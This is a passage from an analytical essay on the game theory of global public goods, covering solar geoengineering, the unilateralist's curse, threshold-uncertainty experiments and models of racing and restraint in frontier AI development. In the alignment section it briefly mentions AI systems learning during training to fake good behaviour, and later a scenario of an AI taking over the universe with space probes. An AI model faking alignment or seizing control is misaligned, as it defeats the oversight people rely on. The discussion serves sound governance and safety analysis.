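Weitzman's example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere to block about 1% of incoming sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had a similar effect, lowering the average surface temperature by about 0.5°C for a year or two. Weitzman cites a 2012 estimate that offsetting this century's projected warming might cost around $8 billion a year, which even a medium-sized economy could afford. A country whose crops were failing in the heat might think this worth the money, while other countries feared changes in their rainfall.

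In Weitzman's model, any state can choose an amount of cooling at no cost, and the others can't undo it. The whole world therefore gets the largest amount any state wants. Mathematically this is the best-shot rule, but here most states would prefer less cooling than they get.

Suppose that ten states with equal populations want different amounts of cooling, from 0.1°C to 1.0°C in steps of 0.1°C. Weitzman proposes treating too much geoengineering as three times as bad as too little, so in this example a state loses 0.75 units of welfare for each tenth of a degree above the amount it wants and 0.25 units for each tenth below.

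| Amount of cooling | Total loss across the ten states |
|---|---|
| None | 13.75 |
| 0.3°C | 9.25 |
| 1.0°C, the free driver's choice | 33.75 |

The free driver gets the amount of geoengineering it wants, but the ten states together would be better off with none than with that much. The best amount for the group is 0.3°C of cooling.

Weitzman shows that states can find this amount by voting. Increasing the cooling would take three quarters of the votes, and decreasing it would take one quarter. Eight of the ten states would vote to go from 0.2 to 0.3°C. Only seven would vote to go on to 0.4°C, and only two to return to 0.2°C, so the level settles at 0.3°C. Since the cooling costs almost nothing, the states don't need to argue about how to share the cost.

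Weitzman admits that the proposal is almost surely naive, since states have rarely let an international vote bind them. The state that wants 1.0°C would have to accept less than a third of that, and the voting rule gives it no reason to do so. His result also depends on every state weighing the two kinds of error the same way.

However, other countries may be able to constrain a free driver more than the model assumes. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so a country would have to keep replacing them, which would give its opponents time to impose sanctions or threaten its aircraft. They would not have that time if a single act did lasting damage.

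Preventing unwanted geoengineering is a weakest-link good, because the least restrained state determines the level of prevention. Assurances from other states could secure restraint in the earlier weakest-link example, but they won't stop a free driver, because it wants to go ahead even if all the others hold back.

### The unilateralist's curse

One state may also impose a bad outcome on the rest by mistake, even if all of them want what is best for the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each carry out solar geoengineering. Nineteen decide that it would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead. When any country can act alone, the one with the most optimistic estimate determines what happens, and its estimate is likely to be too high.

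Suppose the true value of an initiative is −1, so no state should undertake it. Each state estimates the value with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A state acts if its estimate is above zero, which happens about 16% of the time. With *N* states, the chance that at least one acts is therefore about 1 − 0.84ᴺ.

| States able to act | Chance that at least one does |
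|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The figure depends heavily on the governments judging independently. If they all relied on the same evidence and made the same mistakes, it would stay close to 16% however many there were.

Secrets are vulnerable in the same way. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen not to reveal it. Their silence did not stop the staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, from working out the mechanism and publishing it. The staff did so because they believed, rightly or wrongly, that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

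Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They could begin by pooling their evidence, but may still disagree after a full discussion. A majority vote is more reliable. With five states and the errors above, it reduces the chance of wrongly going ahead from 58% to about 3%. But a vote achieves little if one of the five intends to ignore the result, and it may be unfair to consult only the states able to act when everyone will bear the consequences.

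States that can't communicate could each demand stronger evidence before acting. If good and bad initiatives are equally common, four states in the model do best if each acts only when its estimate is above 1. The chance that at least one of them undertakes an initiative worth −1 then falls from 50% to 9%. An initiative worth +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time, because only one of the four has to approve it. A penalty for acting alone could have the same effect, even on a government that sincerely believed its project was safe, as long as it took the penalty into account.

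History offers some evidence against so much caution. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a general habit of conformity might not have improved the past, a concession that the forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses against them. They also suggest that people may remember successes better than failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action too strongly for other reasons. The historical record is also a poor guide to irreversible catastrophes, because nobody would have survived to record the worst of them.

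The curse can also block good initiatives when every party has to agree. Suppose a treaty is truly worth +1 to the world but takes effect only if all ten states ratify it. If each state judges the treaty independently, with the same errors as before, there is an 82% chance that at least one will wrongly reject it.

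## Threshold goods and uncertainty about where the threshold lies

A best-shot good needs one state to contribute and a weakest-link good needs every state, but a threshold good may need any number in between. If states know that number, enough of them may have good reason to restrain themselves even if the rest do not. If they don't know it, their incentives can revert to those of a summation good.

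### Three free places

Suppose the world can tolerate three dangerous AI programmes, but a fourth would lower each of the ten states' payoffs by 3. A state still gains 1 by running a programme. Its best choice depends on how many of the other nine show restraint.

| | Five or fewer others restrain | Exactly six others restrain | Seven or more others restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| This state restrains | −3 | 0 | 0 |
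| This state runs | −2 | −2 | 1 |

In the middle column, the state is pivotal, meaning its choice determines whether the disaster happens. If it restrains itself, it gives up 1 and avoids a loss of 3. In the other two columns, restraining itself means giving up 1 without changing the outcome. In *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*, McBride (2004) calls a contribution in the first column a lost cause and one in the last column redundant. He shows that contributing is worthwhile if the chance of being pivotal is at least what the contributor gives up divided by the value of the good. This ratio is one third here.

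The outcome in which exactly seven states exercise restraint is an equilibrium. The seven get 0 and the other three get 1. If one of the seven started a programme, it would be the fourth state with one, and its payoff would fall to −2. If one of the three stopped its programme, it would give up its gain for no benefit. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, showed more generally that when a group knows the threshold, there is an equilibrium in which the efficient number of people contribute.

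It is also an equilibrium for no state to restrain, since all ten then get −2 and a state that restrained alone would get −3. No other number of restraining states is stable. With eight, for example, any of them could safely start a programme.

The seven-state equilibrium gives the ten states a total of 3, compared with 0 if they all show restraint and −20 if they all run programmes. It does better than universal restraint because the three programmes do no harm. But every state would prefer to be one of the three that run programmes, and there are 120 ways to choose them. As in the game of chicken, a state might try to become one of the three by starting early and making its programme hard to stop, so the prospect of an agreement could speed up the programmes it was meant to limit.

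States could settle the dispute with payments. If each of the three paid 0.7 into a fund for the other seven, all ten would end up with 0.3. They could also agree to draw lots, but they can't leave the matter to chance without an agreement. If each of the other nine states independently restrained with the same probability, the chance that exactly six did so would never exceed about 27%, and restraint is worthwhile for a state only if that chance is at least one third.

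### When nobody knows the number

Now suppose that the tolerated number of programmes is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 9. With four programmes running, disaster follows if the tolerated number is 0, 1, 2 or 3, so its probability is 40%. In general, with *r* programmes running, the probability of disaster is *r*/10 and each state's expected loss is 3 × *r*/10, or 0.3*r*.

| Programmes running | Chance of disaster | Expected damage to each state |
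|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 40% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 100% | 3 |

Each extra programme now adds 0.3 to every state's expected damage, as in the summation example, so the stable coalition again has four members. The other six states run their programmes, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

The disaster is as bad as before, but a state's own programme now has only a one in ten chance of causing it, however many other programmes are running.

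If states can narrow the range enough, the coordination game returns. If they know that the tolerated number is either 3 or 4, a fourth programme has an even chance of causing the disaster. That adds 1.5 to each state's expected damage, which is more than the gain of 1 from going ahead, so seven states restraining is an equilibrium again. If the number could be 2, 3, 4 or 5, each programme from the third to the sixth would add only 0.75, and a state would go ahead. The dividing line is three possible values, the loss of 3 divided by the gain of 1.

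A larger loss has the same effect as a narrower range. If each state would lose 30 in the disaster and the tolerated number could be anything from 0 to 9, each programme would add 3 to a state's own expected damage. Each of the ten states would then restrain, whatever the others did. If they knew the number was three, only seven would restrain. McBride proves, for a large class of cases, that greater uncertainty raises contributions when the good is valuable enough and lowers them when it isn't. His laboratory experiment supported this only moderately, though people contributed more when they thought they were more likely to be pivotal.

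### Uncertainty about the loss and about the threshold

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, compares uncertainty about the threshold with uncertainty about the loss from crossing it. Uncertainty about the loss changes very little. Suppose the ten states know that a fourth programme would cause a disaster, but think each state's loss is equally likely to be 0 or 6. The average loss is still 3, so if governments go by averages, restraint by seven states is still an equilibrium. Cautious governments would have even more reason to restrain.

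In Barrett's climate model, countries can choose how far to cut their emissions, so they can share the effort equally and don't have to compete over who contributes nothing. In one of his examples, with 20 countries, cutting emissions by *q* units costs a country *q*²/2, and each unit cut is worth 1 to every country because it slows ordinary warming. A catastrophe follows unless the cuts total at least 600 units, or 30 per country if shared equally.

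If the other 19 countries each cut 30, a country that cut only 1 would save 449.5 in costs and forgo 29 in ordinary benefits, a net gain of 420.5. It will therefore cut 30 too if it would lose more than 420.5 from the catastrophe. A treaty among all 20 countries then holds without any penalty, because breaking it would bring on the catastrophe. When each country's loss is between 50 and 420.5, avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for the group, but each country would do better by cutting only 1 if the others cut 30.

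Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 590 to 610. To be safe, each country has to cut 30.5. A country that cuts one unit less saves about 29.5, net of the ordinary benefit it forgoes, and raises the chance of catastrophe by only one in 20. To deter this, its loss from a catastrophe has to be at least 29.5 × 20 = 590. The same calculation gives the last column below for the other ranges.

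| Threshold | Loss at which the group should rule out catastrophe | Loss at which each country does its share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 50 | 421 |
| 590–610 | 55 | 590 |
| 550–650 | 78 | 3,150 |
| 500–700 | 113 | 6,800 |
| 450–750 | 153 | 10,950 |

Barrett gives higher figures for the last column, from 8,703 for the narrowest range to 13,323 for the widest. These seem too high, because at a loss of 600 and a range of 590 to 610, no country can gain by cutting less than 30.5 when all the others do their share. But his conclusion still holds with the corrected figures. As the range widens, the loss that would justify full safety for the group rises only about threefold, while the loss needed to make each country do its share rises 26-fold.

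Barrett's result also depends on the loss being limited. Weitzman has argued that some climate catastrophes might be so bad that the expected gain from preventing them is infinite. Every country would then do all it could, whatever the others did, and Barrett acknowledges that coordination would be unnecessary. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone might similarly argue that even a small chance of causing that outcome would outweigh any gain from going ahead. This argument would restrain only governments that accepted that the loss would be that large and that their own programme added to the risk.

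### Testing the theory with poker chips

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested these predictions with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few, each member lost €15. Before choosing, the students proposed a group target and pledged contributions, but the pledges weren't binding.

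When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, none of the ten groups avoided the loss, and none did when both the threshold and the loss were uncertain.

When only the threshold was uncertain, the groups on average proposed a target of 166 chips, pledged 158 and contributed 77. Contributing 77 was too little to avoid the loss even if the threshold had turned out to be 100. The students saw the danger, since they proposed higher targets than when they knew the threshold. But 82% of them contributed less than they had pledged, compared with 2% when the threshold was known.

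In each of the two groups that failed with a known threshold, one student contributed far less than promised. When a group needs every member's contribution to reach the threshold, each member has a strong reason to contribute, but the group fails if anyone falls short. A group could guard against this by aiming above the threshold, but then each member could expect the others' surplus to cover their own shortfall.

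*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) used the same game to find how wide the range of possible thresholds can be before coordination fails. Ten groups of ten students played with each range. An expensive chip cost a student €1 and returned €0.05, so the net cost was €0.95. Dividing the €15 loss by €0.95 gives 15.8, so theory predicts that groups can coordinate if the range is narrower than 15.8 chips and will fail if it is wider.

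| Threshold (chips) | Width of range | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Students who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Behaviour changed where the theory predicted it would. The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss, while no group in the third row avoided it. Students still contributed something where theory predicts they would contribute nothing, partly because the first ten chips were so cheap. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same groups and aren't independent confirmation.

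The students in these experiments knew the odds, but *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) also tested students who didn't. Students in groups of six started with €40 each and contributed over ten rounds. If a group's total fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90% of what they had left. All ten groups that knew the threshold was €120 reached it. When the threshold could be anything from €0 to €240 and the students knew the odds, two groups in ten contributed at least €120 under each of two distributions. When they didn't know the odds either, one group in ten did so in one version and none in the other.

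High early contributions mattered more under uncertainty. In the version where the students knew least about the odds, one group contributed €6 in the first round and only €26 by the end, while another started with €14 and reached €118. Groups that shared the burden equally also tended to contribute more. This suggests that early, visible restraint by several states could help when nobody knows the threshold, though states would still have an incentive to free ride.

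### Early warning

Uncertainty about a threshold may shrink as people get closer to it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether an early warning could help a group that started out not knowing where the threshold was. The study adapted the ten-round game for 240 people at the University of Western Australia, again in groups of six with $40 each. Ten groups played each of four versions. In two of them, players unexpectedly received a narrower range for the threshold after the fifth round.

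| What players knew about the threshold | Groups that contributed at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | 90% | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | 30% | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | 40% | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | 70% | 61% |

The wider warning had little effect. Groups given the more precise one contributed significantly more in the second half of the game. They also avoided the loss more often, but with only ten groups in each version, that difference was not statistically significant.

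Even after the precise warning, only two groups in ten reached $132, the amount that would have made them safe. Split equally, $132 came to $22 a player, just $2 more than for $120. Most groups aimed for the middle of the range and accepted a large remaining risk.

Uncertainty reduced cooperation less here than in the poker-chip experiments, where it cut the chance of success almost to zero. Hurlstone and colleagues find this surprising because their range was wider. One likely reason is that the range started at zero, so every dollar reduced the risk, whereas the first 100 chips did nothing to prevent the loss when the threshold lay between 100 and 200. Players also had ten rounds to respond to one another. They contributed about $101 on average when the range stayed wide, although theory predicted about $11 for selfish players. Uncertainty about the threshold weakens cooperation, but not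 necessarily as much as the theory implies.

A warning may also come too late. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that the best way to learn where a threshold lies is to approach it, and by then it may be impossible to stop. In their experiment, however, players could still contribute half of their money when the warning came.

### What a known threshold would be for AI

For a threshold to hold an AI agreement together in this way, governments would need to know the point at which further development becomes catastrophic. They might define that point by the amount of computation, or compute, used to train a system. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an agreement that would ban training above a set amount of compute, but it also cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls 3- to 60-fold each year. At those rates, a limit that is right today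 would have to be 9 to 3,600 times lower in two years. Training compute may also be a poor guide to a system's danger, because developers can make a system more capable after training by letting it compute for longer on each problem (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

Governments could instead set the limit by what a system can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that the leading companies had set their capability thresholds ad hoc and that these differed substantially. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive common thresholds, but the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support a number, and their estimates for cyberattacks relied on illustrative assumptions. Tests may also fail to reveal how dangerous a system is in use, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the evaluation gap. The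 danger point may also move as safety research advances, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Barnett warns that it may be impossible to know when the world is about to pass a point of no return.

Governments can agree on a limit without knowing the true threshold, and they would be wise to set it low. But disaster won't necessarily strike at the limit they choose. A state that went slightly over it might add only a little to the risk, so fear of catastrophe alone might not stop it. Negotiators can fix only legal thresholds exactly, such as the number of states that must join before a treaty takes effect.

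## Which type frontier AI risk reduction is

Without a known threshold, AI restraint could behave like either a summation good or a weakest-link good. Restraint is only one way to reduce the risks from frontier AI, the most capable systems at any given time. Gardels reports in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that leading AI scientists from China and the West met in Venice in 2024 and called AI safety a global public good. Their recommendations ranged from worldwide research funds to a minimum set of safety measures in every state, and there is no reason to expect countries' contributions to each to combine in the same way.

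### An existing assignment and a revised one

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, looked at whether the theory of public goods can help with the challenges of advanced AI. They match three parts of AI safety to Barrett's types:

- Developing standards for safety assessment is an aggregate effort. They compare it to regulating the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which needed both producing and consuming countries.
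- Basic safety capabilities and monitoring are weakest links, because unsafe development in any location could endanger everyone.
- Breakthroughs are single best efforts. One example is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification.

Blomquist and colleagues offer this as a basis for further research, and it is imprecise in places. A good is weakest-link only if one careless country can cancel out the care of all the others. Harm that starts anywhere and reaches everyone isn't enough, since that is also true of climate change. Their main worry about standards is that developers will move to countries with lighter rules, which is closer to a weakest-link problem than an aggregate one. A breakthrough protects everyone only if everyone uses it.

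Much of the trouble comes from treating the production of a safety measure and its use as one activity. The table separates them.

| Activity | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refraining from dangerous development | Summation, weakest-link or something between | It depends on how the risks of disaster combine |
| Securing model weights | Close to weakest-link | A thief needs only one copy |
| Alignment research | Discovery is close to best-shot, but use is not | One discovery can serve everyone, but each developer has to apply it |
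| Safety standards | Best-shot to write, coordination to choose, and as for development to obey | Obeying a costly standard is a form of restraint |
| Preparing society for misuse | Mostly national, with some best-shot and weakest-link parts | Much of the benefit stays in the country that prepares |

### Weights, standards and preparation

Model weights are the numbers that an AI system learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the system without paying to train it. Suppose five firms have equally dangerous systems, and thieves try to steal the weights from each firm once a year. Their chance of success is 2% at each of four firms and 30% at the fifth, so the chance of at least one theft in a year is 35%. If the fifth firm halves its risk, that chance falls to 22%. If one of the other four halves its risk instead, the chance falls by less than one percentage point. Security is therefore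 a weaker-link good in this example, and it would be closer to a pure weakest-link good if thieves always chose the easiest target. A firm that published its weights would make the others' precautions largely pointless for systems of that ability.

Firms have a private reason to keep their weights from competitors, but they may still spend too little on protecting them because much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), suggests an international definition of a critical AI safety incident that would include the theft of weights, with a reporting window of about 72 hours. A report could give others time to prepare, though it wouldn't recover the stolen copy.

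Writing a safety standard is close to a best-shot good, because one good text can serve every country. Countries then have to agree on the same text, which is a coordination problem as long as they give up little by complying. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville 2021) gives the development of common AI platforms as another example of a coordination problem. If a standard forbids a profitable kind of training, a state may formally accept it but let its firms ignore it. Compliance is then subject to the same incentives as any other restraint.

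Preparing society for misuse includes fixing software flaws before attackers can exploit them and watching for engineered diseases. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, respondents saw vulnerability in nearly every sector but assigned responsibility mainly to AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Hospitals and power companies have to do much of the preparation themselves, and their own countries get much of the benefit, so governments have good reason to act without a treaty. Some preparation is more international. One laboratory could develop a vaccine for everyone, while containing an engineered disease might require every country to do its part, as smallpox eradication did.

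Preparation is unlikely to remove the need for restraint. Even in a scenario where companies and governments took cost-effective measures against AI risks, the experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for all 24 risks in the study, and above 10% for five of them.

### Is alignment research best-shot?

Alignment research, the search for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, resembles a best-shot good because others can easily copy a published discovery. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international Safety Project that would give researchers exceptional computing power and access to models, partly because a public good like AI safety may otherwise be underfunded. Blomquist and colleagues think a powerful state might also find it worthwhile to provide some safety measures alone.

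Before the discovery, however, nobody knows which approach will work. Several attempts may therefore be worthwhile, like backup missions against an asteroid, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate this with ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

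Dung and Mai checked seven real techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as systems learning early in training to fake good behaviour. Three of the cheap techniques share five of the seven weaknesses. One of the three is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's ratings of its answers. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory, but it suggests that more of the same kind of research would provide less protection than the number of techniques implies.

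A larger difficulty is that using a discovery may lower performance as well as cost money. Dung and Mai call this burden a safety tax. One of the techniques with the fewest weaknesses in theory is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect that private firms won't accept the safety tax for it because they would risk falling behind, but suggest that publicly funded projects might.

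In the ten-state example, suppose that each programme gives its own state a benefit of 1 and does 0.3 in damage to every state, including its own. One state then discovers a way to make programmes harmless and shares it freely. If the method costs 0.2 to use, every state adopts it out of self-interest, and the problem is solved. If it costs 0.5, no state will adopt it alone, even though each adoption would spare the ten states a total of 3 in damage. Two states could form a stable agreement to use it, since each would avoid 0.6 in damage at a cost of 0.5. If a third joined, a member would do better by leaving. With only two adopters, the ten states' total loss would fall from 20 to 15, whereas universal adoption would give them a total gain of 5.

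If one unprotected programme could do all the damage, adoption by only two states would achieve nothing. The states would then face a coordination game over adopting a method they all already had. The discovery is a best-shot good in both cases, but the protection it provides depends on how the remaining risks combine.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises what AI researchers from across the world agree on, likewise concludes that developing better tools does little by itself to get people to adopt good practices. Some incidents may persist even though established methods could prevent them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further, arguing that even if researchers understood alignment and developers applied it in every frontier system, people could still use obedient systems to cause a catastrophe.

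Alignment research also overlaps with work to make AI more capable. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system, which could improve oversight but also enable riskier applications. They think developers can separate monitoring tools, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms from capabilities work, but that this is much harder for technical alignment research and methods of supervising very capable systems.

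This overlap can make a technique easier to spread. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes systems more useful as well as less offensive, so firms adopted it for commercial reasons. But a state may keep a technique secret if it would also help a rival build stronger systems. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that verification methods and shared protocols may suit joint research. The best-shot label fits research on these better than it fits alignment research as a whole.

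### Five dangerous programmes

For restraint itself, the type depends on how the risks from different programmes combine. Suppose five programmes each have a 10% chance of causing the same global disaster. If their risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If instead they all rely on the same method of control, and the 10% is the chance that this method doesn't work, then either all five cause the disaster or none does, and the total risk is 10%.

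The middle column of the table combines shared and separate risks. There is a 5% chance that a shared flaw defeats every programme, and each programme also has a separate risk of about 5.3%, which brings its total risk of failure to 10%.

| Programmes still running | Independent risks | Partly shared risks | Fully shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41.0% | 27.5% | 10% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 23.5% | 10% |
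| 3 | 27.1% | 19.2% | 10% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 14.7% | 10% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the risks are independent, successive withdrawals reduce the total by 6.6, 7.3, 8.1, 9 and 10 percentage points. Restraint is close to a summation good in this case, although later withdrawals help somewhat more because fewer other programmes remain that could cause the disaster anyway. If the risk is fully shared, the first four withdrawals don't reduce it and the last eliminates it, which makes restraint a weakest-link good. In the mixed case, each of the first four withdrawals reduces the total by between 4 and 5 points, and the last reduces it by 10.

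The size of each risk matters too. If each programme had an independent 1% chance of causing disaster, every withdrawal would reduce the total risk by about one point, almost as under summation. If each had a 50% chance, the first withdrawal would reduce the total risk by only 3 points, from 97% to 94%, and the last would reduce it by 50 points. So if each programme is very dangerous, restraint is close to a weakest-link good even when the risks are independent.

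When all five programmes run, the total risk is 10% if the risk is fully shared, compared with 41% if the risks are independent. But sharing also makes partial agreements useless. Merging the five into one joint programme, as risky as each of the originals, would remove about three quarters of the danger if the risks were independent, but none of it if they were fully shared.

### Conitzer's game

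Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, shows how this difference changes what the parties want to do. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system creates a better one, which creates a better one still, and so on. Two players, such as companies or countries, each decide whether to start the process. Starting it gives a player a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of *r* to both.

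If neither player starts, both get 0. If the risks add up and both players start, each gets 1 − 2*r*. If only one starts, that player gets 1 − *r* and the other gets −*r*. At the opposite extreme, a second process adds no risk, so each player gets 1 − *r* when both start. The table gives each player's payoff when both start and describes the resulting game. Conitzer works through the three cases in which risks add and the last case in which they don't. The other two follow from the same formulas.

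| Damage *r* | Risks add | Risks don't add |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2: both start, and both gain | 3/4: both start, and both gain |
| 3/4 | −1/2: prisoners' dilemma | 1/4: both start, and both gain |
| 3/2 | −2: neither starts, whatever the other does | −1/2: coordination game |

When the risks add up, starting changes a player's payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the other does. Each player therefore starts if *r* is below 1, but if *r* is above 1/2, both end up worse off than if neither had started. The game is a prisoners' dilemma only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. With ten players, it would be one for any *r* between 1/10 and 1, which includes the damage of 0.3 in the ten-state example.

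When the risks don't add up, the dilemma disappears. With *r* at 3/4, both players prefer both starting to neither starting, though this may be a bad outcome for everyone else, who may bear the risk without receiving the benefit. With *r* at 3/2, neither player would start alone, but each will start if the other does. Conitzer thinks this is closer to the common argument that somebody else will go ahead anyway, so one might as well get the benefits.

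Conitzer explains the last case with a story about two tenants who share a house. The builder may have used extremely flammable materials, in which case the whole house will burn down if either tenant lights candles. A tenant living alone would not light any. But if one tenant lights candles regardless, the other can't save the house by abstaining and may as well enjoy some too. Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in this situation and suggests the best explanation is habit. Perhaps both tenants used to burn tiny candles safely, and now the shops sell only large ones. AI developers may similarly be so used to pushing ahead with less powerful systems that they expect one another to continue.

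Conitzer thinks the players should be able to coordinate on the safer course. This may be hard even without habit. When *r* is 3/2, a player does better by holding back only if the other player is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. At even odds, the average payoff is −0.5 for starting and −0.75 for holding back. Holding back is better at those odds only if *r* is above 2.

The truth is probably somewhere between the two extremes, as Conitzer says. Suppose a second process adds a fraction *s* of the damage that the first one does. A player who expects the other to start then gains 1 − *rs* by starting as well. With *r* at 3/2, this is positive if *s* is below two thirds, so the risks don't have to overlap completely for the coordination game to arise.

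The players may also disagree about *r*. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group on the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. Its members' suggestions ranged from reducing cyber vulnerabilities to making sure that an AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes, apparently because they imagined very different outcomes. Suppose an optimist thinks *r* is 1/4 and a pessimist thinks it is 3/2. The optimist starts whether or not the risks add up. If they add up, the pessimist still holds back. If they don't, the optimist's decision to start draws the pessimist into the race too, because the pessimist then expects −3/2 from holding back and −1/2 from starting.

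Conitzer assumes that one player's process affects the other only through the shared risk. A gain from being ahead would change the payoffs.

### When the risk depends on the leader

A programme far behind the most advanced one may add hardly any danger. Fudenberg and Koh model this case with two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, between 0 (a complete pause) and 1. A safety threshold, which might represent progress in alignment research or in society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible whenever the more advanced firm is above this threshold, and the risk doesn't fall as that firm moves further above it. The other firm's capability doesn't affect the risk.

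Safety therefore depends on the firm that has gone furthest, much as a weakest-link good depends on whoever contributes least. But a firm that is well behind can race without adding to the danger until it catches up. If the leader pauses, the danger doesn't end at once, because the systems it has already built remain risky until safety catches up with them.

Each unit of capability raises a firm's profits by α and lowers its rival's by a smaller amount β, and a disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. The firms can race, developing at full speed for ever, or pace, staying level with the safety threshold once they reach it. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual risks. The middle column uses α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2.

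| Effective hazard | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing isn't |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing isn't |

If both firms race, each unit of progress raises profits at a rate of only α − β, because the rival advances too, so a fairly small risk outweighs the gain. But a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up the full α, so only a larger risk justifies slowing down alone. When the risk is between these two levels, both firms would prefer that both slow down, but neither will want to if the other will race regardless. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples in this range, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, ends up with about 1.5%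 less than if it had raced from the start.

None of the three regions is a prisoners' dilemma for the firms. Below the lower limit, both firms earn more by racing, despite the risk, because the model assumes they count only their own lost profits. The people who would suffer in a disaster might want them to pace, but an agreement between the firms to pace wouldn't help, since neither wants the other to keep it. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms counted losses beyond their own.

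Hidden capabilities can bring the dilemma back. In another version of the model, a firm's progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when it deploys the new system, after a delay. A firm can therefore cheat and build a lead before its rival responds. Between the two limits, pacing then holds only if the delay is short enough.

The greater the hazard, the longer the delay that pacing can survive. Suppose the hazard is constant above the threshold, and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, as in several of the paper's examples. With a hazard of 0.6, pacing fails if the delay lets a cheating firm raise its profits by more than about 9% before the rival's faster development takes effect. With a hazard of 0.9, the figure is about 84%. Above the upper limit, pacing can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased systems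 could shorten or eliminate the delay.

Faster safety progress also favours pacing. If *g* were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the limits in the example would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because the firms would gain so little extra capability by racing. Alignment research can therefore support restraint even before it makes the most advanced systems safe. But it may have to come early. A leader far above the threshold prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and continued risk.

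### Evidence that would distinguish the cases

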